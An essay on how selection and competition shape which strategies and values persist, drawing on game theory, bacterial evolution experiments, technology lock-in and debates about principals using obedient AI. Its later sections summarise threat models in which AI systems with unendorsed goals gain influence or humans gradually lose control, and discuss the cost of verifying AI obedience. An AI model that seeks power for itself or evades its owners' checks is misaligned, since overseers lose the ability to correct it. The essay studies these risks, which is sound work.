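The standard example is the hawk and dove game, which grew out of John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on why animals so often avoid serious fights. Suppose principals meet in random pairs to compete for a contract that adds 2 points to the winner's growth. A hawk always fights. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares the contract equally with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

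| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a dove earns 1 − h. When 10% are hawks, hawks earn 1.7 and doves earn 0.9, so hawks become more common. When 90% are hawks, hawks earn −0.7 and doves earn 0.1, so doves become more common. The payoffs are equal when half the population are hawks, and selection pushes the population back toward that mix. Biologists call this *negative frequency dependence*: a type does worse relative to the other as it becomes more common.

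The growth-maximizing strategy is therefore to fight among doves and yield among hawks. At the even mix, both strategies earn the same, so competitors can keep different strategies and perform equally well. A poverty reliever that refuses to fight on principle loses nothing at this mix. But everyone earns 0.5, half of the 1 they would earn if all were doves. An all-dove population can't last under selection, because a single hawk in it would earn 2.

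A principal that tosses a coin to choose its strategy before each contest also earns 0.5 at the even mix, so everyone might follow that one rule instead of specializing.

When only two principals compete and they meet every time, their payoffs can be unequal. If one will always fight, the other does best by yielding, which earns 0 instead of −1. The fighter then earns 2 in every contest and takes a growing share of their combined wealth. Which one becomes the fighter may depend only on who committed to fighting first.

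### When every strategy has one that beats it

Strategies can also form a cycle. Suppose A keeps lawyers to sue its rivals and to defend itself, B keeps no lawyers, and C keeps lawyers only for defence. A beats B in court. B beats C when nobody is suing, because it has no legal bills. C beats A because it defeats A's lawsuits and spends less.

Suppose each encounter adds one point to the winner's growth and takes one from the loser's. If 80% of principals use B and 10% use each of the others, A earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, B earns nothing and C loses 0.7. A spreads, which helps C, and C's spread then helps B. With these payoffs and selection alone, the shares keep cycling indefinitely. All three strategies have the same average growth over a full cycle, but an observer who looked at any one decade would probably conclude that one of them was best.

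When strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, their shares of the population can rise and fall in turn. If a loss reduces a strategy's growth more than a win increases it, these swings widen until one strategy nearly disappears. If C then dies out by chance, A takes over because it beats B.

In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues built a cycle of this kind from three strains of *E. coli*. One strain made a toxin, one was vulnerable to it, and one resisted it but grew more slowly as a result. All three persisted on a plate, where bacteria compete mainly with their neighbours. In a shaken flask, where the strains all mixed, soon only the resistant one was left. Principals in a single world market also all compete with one another, so a cycle may not keep their strategies different for long either.

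Principals can also respond to the cycle by using whatever beats the most common strategy. This rule would outgrow A, B and C as long as few others followed it. If everyone followed it, they would all switch together and none would outgrow the others.

### Bacteria that share a flask

Lenski's 12 populations are kept separate, but lineages within the same flask interact. In the population called Ara−2, two lineages split after about 6,500 generations, and neither has displaced the other. Researchers call them L and S, for the large and small colonies they form on certain plates. L grows faster while the glucose lasts, but S survives better afterwards and feeds on the waste acetate.

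*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) explains the coexistence by two biochemical constraints. Cells that grow faster on glucose have to release more acetate, and they take longer to start eating acetate once the glucose is gone. Fast growers therefore leave acetate for a rival that grows more slowly on glucose but switches sooner. In more than 14,000 generations, no single strain emerged that could replace both types.

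Researchers test whether two lineages can coexist by mixing them twice, once with the first lineage scarce and once with it common. If each lineage gains share when it is scarce, neither can eliminate the other. At the proportions where neither gains share, the two grow equally fast by different methods.

Such pairs were common in Lenski's experiment. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that nine of the 12 populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. Most of the evidence for this comes from DNA sequencing. In some populations, new mutations kept spreading through each lineage for more than 10,000 generations without either lineage driving out the other. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* argues that ordinary competition between mutations can hardly explain this,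 so the lineages probably affect each other's environment. Ara−2 is the only population for which it cites a direct demonstration that the rare type has an advantage.

According to the LTEE, the website of Lenski's experiment, the bacteria that evolved to use citrate released substances such as succinate and malate, and bacteria that could not use citrate evolved to feed on these. The number of limiting resources in the flask rose from one to at least five. The two types coexisted for a long time, but the bacteria that could not use citrate eventually died out.

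Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, tested whether the same partnership would form again by removing L and letting S evolve alone. In two of 12 cultures, a new type with large colonies appeared within about 60 generations. It appeared in none of 48 cultures started from later samples of S, but in a richer medium it arose within days in nearly all cultures, whichever sample they came from. Many clones of the new type could coexist with S.

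However, the new type gained its advantage after the glucose ran out, whereas L, in the early samples, had outgrown S while glucose lasted. The new type also failed to invade when L and S were both present. The flask could support one other type alongside S, and L remained that type because it was there first.

The split was more repeatable in another experiment. *Can You Sequence Ecology?* describes ten *E. coli* populations that evolved on a mixture of glucose and acetate. Each produced the same two types. One grew faster on glucose but switched slowly to acetate, and the other grew more slowly but switched at once. Either type could spread when rare in a population of the other. An observer could therefore have predicted the mix of strategies in an eleventh population without knowing which cells would found each type.

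Long coexistence may start from very small differences. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, tested five beneficial mutations from the early generations of Lenski's experiment, singly and in pairs. They started competitions with one strain making up about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the mixture. In roughly 80% of the pairings, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and it usually shrank as the strain spread.

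In most pairings, the fitter strain's advantage shrank as it became more common but didn't disappear. A simple model by the same researchers shows one reason. A strain's daily gain is the difference in growth rates multiplied by the time until the glucose runs out, and a fast strain uses up the glucose sooner when it is in the majority. If it grows 10% faster than its rival, the glucose runs out about 9% sooner when it dominates, so its daily gain is also about 9% smaller. This slows its takeover but cannot prevent it. Coexistence requires the advantage to change sign, which happened in only two pairings, and the model can't explain those two. A February 2026 abstract on the LTEE website describes the net effect as a balance between opposing forces at different stages of the day.

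Ascensao and colleagues also found that comparing two strains through a common rival could mispredict how they would do against each other, typically by around 20 percentage points in either direction. This is weaker than a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But it means that a principal may lose to a rival in direct competition even if it has outperformed a market index by more than the rival has.

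It is unclear how far these results extend beyond *E. coli*. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions whether stable coexistence is a general feature of long experiments. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* likewise found no separate lineages in about 3,000 generations with several other kinds of microbe. It adds that new lineages in Lenski's experiment took an average of about 16,000 generations to emerge, so both studies may have stopped too early to see many of them.

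### When popularity makes a strategy better

Some strategies improve as competitors adopt them. A payment system is worth more when more shops accept it, and a machine is easier to repair when many mechanics know it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the choice between two such technologies in 1989. In his model, users arrive one at a time, in random order, and never change their minds. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each also gains from every earlier user who chose the same technology. A user who prefers A will choose B when

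B's lead in users > preference gap / gain per earlier user

Suppose people who prefer A value it at 10 points more than B, and each earlier user of an option adds 2 points to its value. They will switch to B when it leads by more than 5 users, so a lead of 6 is enough. People who prefer B value it at only 4 points more, so they will switch when A leads by 3. Until then, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one at random. It takes 18 users on average for either option to gain the lead it needs. After that, everyone picks the leader, so its lead keeps growing.

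A reaches its winning lead first with probability 6/(6 + 3), or two-thirds. B wins the rest of the time, although the average user would be 3 points better off if everyone used A. Users converge on a single technology in every run, but the arrival order of the first few users determines which one. In David's terms, the process has two absorbing regions, one for each technology.

The furniture firm could leave its local peak by itself, but a user of B who switches to A alone gains little, because the benefit comes from other people using A. However, Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology. An owner of A could pay the first few users to choose it, and paying three early customers would cost little compared with the value of the market they would secure. Increasing returns therefore favour principals that can afford early losses.

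### Does the inferior choice last?

David's 1985 article made the typewriter keyboard the best-known case of lock-in. On his account, the inventors of the QWERTY layout arranged the letters partly to keep the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned to type by touch on QWERTY machines, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that employers used. The layout remained after jamming stopped being a problem. August Dvorak patented an alternative in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

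Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study badly controlled and suspected that Dvorak had been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, typists practicing four hours a day on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days to regain their former speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then received the same further training, the QWERTY typists improved more. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if retraining had paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have profited from it without waiting for others to switch.

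They later argued more generally that markets rarely stay with a choice that people know to be inferior and could afford to replace, because someone can make money by organizing the change. David replied that path dependence describes how a process unfolds and doesn't require the winner to be inefficient.

The keyboard's history seems to support both of them on their main points. An early accident settled which layout the world uses, but the evidence that this puts typists at much of a disadvantage is weak. We should expect this if people can organize a joint switch with some effort, because they will tolerate small losses and fix large ones. Lock-in should then make strategies depend on history more than it harms performance.

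### Replaying a market for songs

The history of typewriters can't be rerun, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts were able to run a music market several times. In their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, 14,341 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many people in the same world had already downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so the experiment was a parallel replay, like the ones with bacteria.

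When visitors could see the counts, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads, and which songs were most popular varied more across the eight worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed songs by popularity instead of arranging them at random.

The listeners who saw no counts provide a measure of each song's appeal. Among them, "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th out of 48, but it finished first in one world and 40th in another. A song in these listeners' top five had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so chance mattered most for those in between.

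In a study published in 2008, Salganik and Watts showed new visitors a false ranking that put the popular songs at the bottom. Most songs that the ranking favoured became more popular, but the very best songs gradually regained their popularity. This is some evidence that a large difference in quality can overcome a bad start. But the test was mild, because having many downloads doesn't make a song sound better. When a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, as a payment system does, a better rival would have more to overcome.

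### Do more niches protect different owners?

Rarity and niches are central to *Evolution and Freedom*, an essay on the LessWrong forum that disputes the claim that markets will eventually belong to agents who maximize money. It continues the essay *Against Money Maximalism*, which distinguishes investors, who use money mainly to get more money, from collectors, who use it to buy other things they value. The accumulator is an investor in this sense, while the museum founder is a collector even if it invests for fifty years first.

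The essay argues that selection is better at removing losers than at producing maximizers. For example, most companies set prices by adding a markup to their costs, not by the calculation that economists recommend. A business can also last indefinitely by breaking even. The world's airlines earned profits of only 0.8% of revenue between 1945 and 2000 and lost more in the next decade than they had ever made, but the industry still operates.

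This fits Alchian's view of firms, but a fortune that only breaks even becomes a smaller share of a growing economy. Air travel survived as a business even though many of its investors would have done better elsewhere.

The essay next argues that growth opens new niches faster than competition closes old ones. The evolution of trees created niches for nesting birds and wood-rotting fungi. Some parasites pass through several host species in a single lifetime, which looks like an absurd way to maximize fitness but works well enough to persist. Similarly, a larger market can support businesses that a smaller one could not. The acetate-eating bacteria in Lenski's flasks support this argument, because their niche arose without anyone designing it.

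But patient reinvestors can gain share in every niche. Suppose the museum founder and the accumulator each own half the restaurants and half the forests, and manage them equally well. The founder spends 2% of its wealth a year on museums, and the accumulator reinvests everything. After a century the founder owns about 12% of each and the accumulator owns the rest, though the economy is as varied as before.

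Something similar happened within the coexisting bacterial lineages, L and S. Both persisted, but within each, new mutants kept replacing their relatives. An advantage from being rare protects a strategy, but not any particular family that uses it.

A niche can also fill up. If the accumulator keeps opening restaurants, the return on restaurants falls for both owners, so the gap of 2 points a year between them remains. The accumulator can also put its money into something else. To protect the founder, spending on museums would have to bring in money, preferably more when few owners did it.

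That could happen. The essay's last argument is that a market rewards whatever people demand, much as peahens preserve the peacock's costly tail by preferring it. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) applies the comparison to AI models, where customers who prefer one company's model give that company the revenue to make more like it. If customers preferred restaurants whose owners build museums, and paid enough extra to cover the 2%, the founder would keep up with the accumulator. But a market weights demand by money, so if people who care about museums own less each decade, they will have less influence over what it rewards, unless people who live on wages share their taste.

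*Evolution and Freedom* is more convincing when it argues that a cause's poor prospects are no reason to change one's values. A forecast that the accumulator will own nearly everything is not evidence about whether poverty matters, though it may affect how much the poverty reliever gives now and how much it keeps for later.

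## Principals with obedient AI: which values can match the fastest grower

The museum founder, the poverty reliever and the accumulator start with equal capital and have equally capable, obedient AI systems, so any gap that opens between them must come from luck or from their values.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), considers a world that humans share with AI systems whose goals nobody endorses. Christiano assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money, can later be used for almost any purpose. "Stealing" a strategy means imitating it. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain symmetrical games has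 no guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same strategy.

If the assumption holds for principals, the museum founder can do whatever the accumulator does, then build its museums at the end. The turnpike theorems support a similar strategy, but they don't cover rivals who fight back.

The case for the assumption rests on symmetry. Suppose an AI with alien goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans form 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, every group should do as well as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the influence. Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games the players' shares always add up to 1, and the theorem requires that the rules treat all players alike. For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can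 expect a combined share of at least (k − 1)/k.

To get that share, the coalition splits into k − 1 groups of its rival's size. Each group independently picks its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the rival. The rival and the groups are then interchangeable, so each expects the same share, which is at most 1/k. With k = 3, the museum founder and the poverty reliever together own two-thirds of the capital and can hold the accumulator to an expected third of whatever the three are competing for.

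A minority has no such guarantee. In another of Jessica Taylor's games, everyone picks one of many options, and only those who match the majority's choice get anything. A coalition with just over half the players can pick an option at random, keep it secret and take nearly everything. The accumulator and the museum founder could shut out the poverty reliever this way.

The coalition also has to know its rival's strategy. The best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances, so the coalition must copy the rule its rival uses to choose a plan for given circumstances. Jessica Taylor says it is not obvious how to infer that rule from a rival's behaviour. Equally capable AI systems reduce this problem, because each can work out a good plan for its own position. The requirement that shares add up to 1 is harder to satisfy, because wars destroy resources and trade creates them.

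### Eleven ways the assumption can fail

Christiano listed eleven reasons why the assumption might be false. Obedient AI removes only one of them completely:

| Reason for failure | If every AI obeys its principal |
|---|---|
| 1. Some aims are harder to give to an AI | Gone |
| 2. Values drift over generations | Weaker, if heirs let the AI keep to the founder's aims |
| 3. Organizations are also hard to control | Weaker, unless the AI obeys the organization and not its owners |
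| 4. People are physically fragile | Remains |
| 5. Rivals can manipulate people | Remains, since the AI also obeys a manipulated owner |
| 6. Some values are easier to argue for | Remains |
| 7. Threats and bargaining favour some values | Remains |
| 8. Some competitors are more reckless | Remains |
| 9. Simple aims are easier to unite around | Remains for groups, but matters less for a single owner |
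| 10. Our world may be a simulation | Unaffected, and very speculative |
| 11. People want other things besides influence | Remains |

An AI can also obey too literally. Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will lose to one that simply pursues a goal well. Christiano replied that he had in mind orders closer to "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than to "Start a car company". That answers the objection only for owners who are willing to delegate that much. If the museum founder insists on choosing the investments, the AI will carry out the founder's bad choices, and growth will depend on the principal's own skill.

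### Which costs a fortune can outgrow

Human owners need food, shelter and protection from attack. A rival fund that has no human owner, or doesn't care what happens to its owner, saves that expense and can threaten things that humans need, for instance by releasing a plague.

How much this matters in the long run depends on whether the cost of protection grows with the fortune. Suppose protecting the museum founder costs $100,000 a year, and the founder's $10 million earns 5% a year. The founder can set aside $2 million to pay for protection indefinitely and invest the other $8 million as an unprotected rival would, staying 20% behind. If protection instead costs 1% of the fortune every year, because a richer target attracts more attacks, the founder has 37% of the rival's wealth after a century and less than 1% after five centuries.

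Spending on present aims can reduce a principal's share of influence once or repeatedly. Christiano imagined that the humans with 99% of the world's resources put only a tenth of them into gaining influence, while the AI with 1% used everything it had. The AI might then end up with about 10% of the influence. He regarded this as a one-time loss, and added that a majority might recover some of it by taxing those who save. But under market selection, the poverty reliever that gives away 2% of its wealth every year eventually loses almost all its share.

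Both can be right, because they describe different ways of spending. The poverty reliever could make a one-time gift of half its capital to today's poor and put the other half into a fund that reinvests everything. The fund would grow as fast as the accumulator's fortune, so it would always be worth a third of the two combined. This plan suits a principal that cares about the distant future for its own sake, but not one that always values this year's poor more than next year's. Wei Dai also pointed out that even a one-time loss of influence could forfeit much of the future's potential value.

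Scruples about means differ in the same way. If the poverty reliever won't lend to poor households at high interest but many other investors will, competition among them should bring the return on those loans down towards what other investments pay for similar risk, so the refusal costs little. A principal that refuses to deceive anyone gives up a method that could help in every negotiation, so its loss may grow with its business. But it may also gain, because others can make agreements with it that they would not risk with a liar.

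In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the possibility that the most competitive way to run a society involves exploitation or tyranny. Free societies have done well over the past century, but he regards that as a small sample of the possible political systems. A principal that objects to tyranny could not copy such a strategy without defeating its own purpose.

### Recklessness and threats

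A principal that owns little of the world has less to lose from destroying it. Suppose the world's wealth is 1,000 units, and an experiment earns 1 unit for whoever runs it but has a 1% chance of destroying everything. A principal with 500 units would lose 5 on average, so it refuses. A principal with 50 units would lose only 0.5 on average, so it goes ahead, although the others bear most of the risk. If it runs the experiment every year, the world has a 37% chance of lasting a century. For as long as the world does last, that principal will probably grow faster than its careful rivals.

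Larger principals could copy the experiment, but they would be worse off by their own standards. They could also pay the small principal to stop, but that would reward it for being dangerous.

Wei Dai devised a game to show that two equally powerful competitors can do very differently because they want different things. At most one of them can win, and they value the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
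|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and has a button. If A presses it, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, so that B wins, or pass the button to B. B then has the same choices, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If B gets the button, it will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

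A gives up because it finds B's victory fairly acceptable, while A's victory is worth nothing to B. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would press the button. Moving second would not help A either, because B could expect only 1.5 from passing and would press at once, leaving A no chance of winning.

When A moves first, nobody presses the button, and no other outcome would be better for both. The game therefore shows that a principal willing to risk everything can gain from a more cautious or generous one without doing anything destructive, not that competition must be wasteful. In a contest with the accumulator, the poverty reliever might be A if it thinks the accumulator's factories would at least give poor people work.

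Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the problem is smaller among principals who care mostly about resources in the distant future. If their AI systems are obedient, he expects these principals to compete for a nearly fixed total. He made an exception for physical disasters such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If anyone could trigger such a disaster, even a principal with very few resources could destroy what the others had.

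### Principals that want only growth

Carlsmith's talk distinguishes an ordinary arms race from competition with a side that wants the race itself. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else, so they gain from an agreement if they can enforce it. Carlsmith calls values that seek only to grow and consume resources "locust-like". A principal with such values might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A principal that wants to use the galaxy, even just to make paperclips, would not copy that strategy.

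In a small model of such a race by Wei Dai, two principals each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns part of what it owns, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to what they burned. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

If both want to own as much as possible, each does best by burning 0.25. Each then has 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had 1 if they had agreed to split the second galaxy.

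Now suppose B cares only about how much of the second galaxy it takes, so it burns its entire 0.5. A's best reply is to burn about 0.21, which leaves it with 0.29 of the first galaxy and wins it 0.29 of the second, for a total of 0.59. B takes 0.71 of the second galaxy, so it ends up with more than A even though it burned everything it had.

Carlsmith says no bargain would suit principals like this. In the model, that is true only if B wants the burning for its own sake. If B only wants new territory, A could offer it three-quarters of the second galaxy on the condition that B burns nothing. B would get more territory than by racing, and A would have 0.75 instead of 0.59. But A would also need to stop B from using the saved fuel in the next race.

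The accumulator is easier to deal with. It wants to own things and loses when they are destroyed, so it would accept the peaceful split. Carlsmith admitted to his audience that he had chosen the rival's values to make the problem as hard as possible. But he suspects that selection favours principals that start to value power or growth for its own sake.

How much a principal gains by burning more resources depends on physics. Greenblatt guesses that ships could travel at close to the greatest useful speed using a small fraction of the available resources. Wei Dai answers that a principal could still gain by sending more ships. A commenter on the talk gave about an 80% chance that defence in space takes far fewer resources than attack. On that view, whoever arrives first can protect a galaxy with few resources, and making no effort to restrain growth-only principals would lose about a fifth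 of the future's value on average. Nobody in the exchange supported these guesses with a detailed calculation.

Carlsmith doubts that one can rank values by competitiveness at all. Which competitor wins can depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A principal that wants only growth might therefore win a race across empty space but do badly where success depends on others' trust. Strategies can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

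### Restraining competition or adapting to it

If an agreement cannot restrain growth-only principals, others may have to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating AI systems with such values, and limits on space settlement, reproduction, technical progress and military strength.

Carlsmith finds these remedies frightening. A power strong enough to enforce them everywhere could become a tyranny, or could protect incompetent monopolies and stop people from learning anything new. He compares such a power to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. It would also have to keep watch indefinitely, because competition goes on inside every organization, including the enforcer. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on growth-only values.

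The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to win in the end, and he fears restraints on competition more than competition itself. In his account, early human groups made rules against violence and selfish alliances, but evolution favored those best at evading them. War was the main force shaping cultures in the farming era, and capitalism was in the industrial era. Moral norms adjusted to each. Hanson thinks that competing nations began to limit capitalism around 1900, and that since the Second World War a fast-changing culture has come to limit both capitalism and war. He argues that this culture now drifts in harmful directions because too little selection acts on it. In *My Politics*, he warns that our civilization will fall unless someone fixes this drift, and that we can save parts of it only "by mixing them into a more adaptive package". He would most like to save open intellectual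 inquiry.

Hanson's argument is strongest where values pass imperfectly between generations and the groups that hold them can die out. If AI systems keep an owner's aims unchanged, that process slows or stops. If culture has restrained capitalism since the Second World War, as Hanson says, then the strongest selective force doesn't always prevail quickly. One of his readers asked why psychopaths are so rare if ruthlessness is an advantage. The likely answer is that ruthlessness, like fighting in the hawk and dove game, works best when few others practise it.

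But Hanson's advice could work well for the museum founder, which can pursue its unusual aim through an ordinary strategy of rapid growth. Hanson suggests foundations that reinvest all their returns until interest rates fall to the economy's growth rate. At that point, a foundation would have to reinvest everything just to keep its share of the economy, so the museum founder would start to lose share as soon as it began building museums.

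### Would human owners stay in control?

All of this assumes that principals keep control of their property. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. Economies, states and cultures have served people's interests largely because they depended on people's work and cooperation. Once machines do the work better, that reason disappears. Companies that profit from replacing people would also push governments and the public to accept more of it, so a loss of influence in one area would speed up losses in the others.

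Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need disobedient AI or leave a few humans with nearly all the power. If wages vanish, income goes to the human owners of capital, and obedient AI systems can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could make more of them so cheaply that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them. Davidson also doubts that a few dozen leaders of states and companies would compete until they had all lost control, since truthful AI advisers would warn them. He thinks outcomes in which every human loses power despite obedient AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

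An older essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), gives a reason to doubt that today's owners would remain the richest. When the industrial revolution created factories and other new forms of capital, industrialists who started with much less soon became richer than landowners. Davidson's argument suggests that an obedient AI would have moved a landowner's money into factories in time, but the landowner would also have needed access to those investments. *Capital in the 22nd Century* points out that a sultan can buy into private AI companies that ordinary pension savers cannot. Even with equally skilled AIs, the three principals would therefore earn different returns if only one of them could buy the best assets.

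Kulveit replied that owning something is different from controlling it. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has no say in how the government uses it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded one and drove out another. That history suggests owners would notice and resist an attempt to take their power, though it doesn't show that they would win.

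Kulveit also expects the AI systems of companies and governments to obey those organizations rather than any person in them. If the principal is a state, its AI can obey it perfectly while every citizen and minister loses influence. Greenblatt answers that shareholders and directors want to keep their power, would ask AI systems whether a proposed arrangement threatened it, and would vote against any that did. Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much control such people have even now, since leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them.

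### Does keeping control slow growth?

One of the paper's co-authors put the disagreement into a simple model. The humans in group A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible within a week. The humans in group B do the same, but insist on staying in charge. Whichever group is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The co-author predicted that group A would survive but its humans would lose power.

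Greenblatt disagreed. If B's AI is obedient, it can seek power in the same ways as A's, keep a few humans alive using trivial resources, and let them decide at the end how to use what it has gained. B then has almost an even chance of winning. He also considered what happens if making an AI obedient takes extra work. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months. If B spends a month on the extra work, it still finishes first in a third of cases. If the work succeeds half the time, B wins with its humans in charge in one case out of six. This is a one-time reduction to a third of its original chance.

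Greenblatt thought the main disagreement was whether staying in control sets an owner back once or continually. That seems to depend on what control involves. A shareholder who can dismiss the managers and decide how to use the profits takes up very little of a company's time. But the co-author noted that AI systems could soon simulate a human meeting in seconds, so an owner who insists on real meetings would delay every decision by hours or weeks.

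Checking is harder to avoid, because even the owner of a perfectly obedient AI may not know that it is obedient. The co-author expects reliable checks to keep taking a lot of resources, and fears that people who skip them will win. A principal who checked its obedient AI would then lose ground to a rival who skipped the checks and whose AI happened to be obedient too. The problem would disappear only if owners could verify obedience with few resources, or needed to verify it only once.

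### What would make divergence permanent

Even if the principals stay in control, their different values will keep shaping what happens to the world's resources only if their property remains secure. David Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, doubts that it would. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he imagines a few humans who own an enormous machine economy but don't produce anything or make its decisions, and says it is unclear whether anyone would keep respecting their property rights. Owners without jobs are also more vulnerable than workers, who can still earn a wage if they lose their savings.

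If AI did make property secure, wealth could become much harder to lose. *Capital in the 22nd Century* says that the shocks that have repeatedly broken up great fortunes might disappear, especially if owners never died or could control what their descendants did with the money. It concludes that only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* considers a similar future, in which children live in their parents' shadow and nobody can rise or fall.

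Secure property protects what a principal owns but not its share of the total. If the accumulator keeps growing faster, the poverty reliever's share still shrinks towards zero. The share can stop shrinking if there is eventually nothing left to claim. Suppose the two start equally rich, and the accumulator's wealth can grow a millionfold before everything has an owner able to defend it. If the accumulator grows at 5% a year and the poverty reliever at 3% because it gives away 2%, the millionfold growth takes about 276 years, and the accumulator ends up about 250 times as rich as the poverty reliever. If AI raises the accumulator's growth to 50% and the poverty reliever still gives away 2% a year, it takes 28 years, and the accumulator ends up 1.7 times as rich. From then on, the poverty reliever can keep its share by living on its income and never selling what produces it.

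Faster growth may protect generous principals, because it shortens the period of competition in which giving makes them fall behind. A principal would not get this protection if it gave away a larger fraction of its wealth as returns rose. Under the Ramsey rule, a principal with a relative risk aversion of 1 would not increase that fraction.

The principals' values also have to remain stable. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make this technically possible for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the founding aims differently. Digital systems can store exact copies of detailed values, compare the copies and correct errors. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution built from such systems could pursue almost any values if it were strong enough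 to defend itself. The technology could preserve growth-only values as easily as the wish to build museums.

Carlsmith notes that a principal that doesn't mind if its values change can save the resources needed to preserve them. That saving is probably small, since digital copies take few resources to make. The museum founder's heirs may be a greater danger to the museum's aims, if the law lets them give the AI new instructions.

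Finally, principals with different aims need agreements that last. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that everyone would come to share the same values, even with plenty of time to reflect. They are more hopeful about bargains, because groups that want different things can often trade so that each gets most of what it wants. For example, the museum founder might care mainly about a few old cities, and the poverty reliever about farmland and medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that threats could destroy much of what such bargains would achieve.

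An agreement also has to include everyone who could wreck it. If half the parties let their AI systems negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues. Even willing parties may disagree about how to divide the gains, because there is often no obviously correct division.

In Wei Dai's game, an enforced agreement not to press the button would change the outcome. A would pass and compete instead of surrendering, and each player would win half the time. A would expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, more than the 2 it gets by surrendering. But B would oppose the agreement, because it would expect only 1.5 instead of the 3 it gets when A surrenders.
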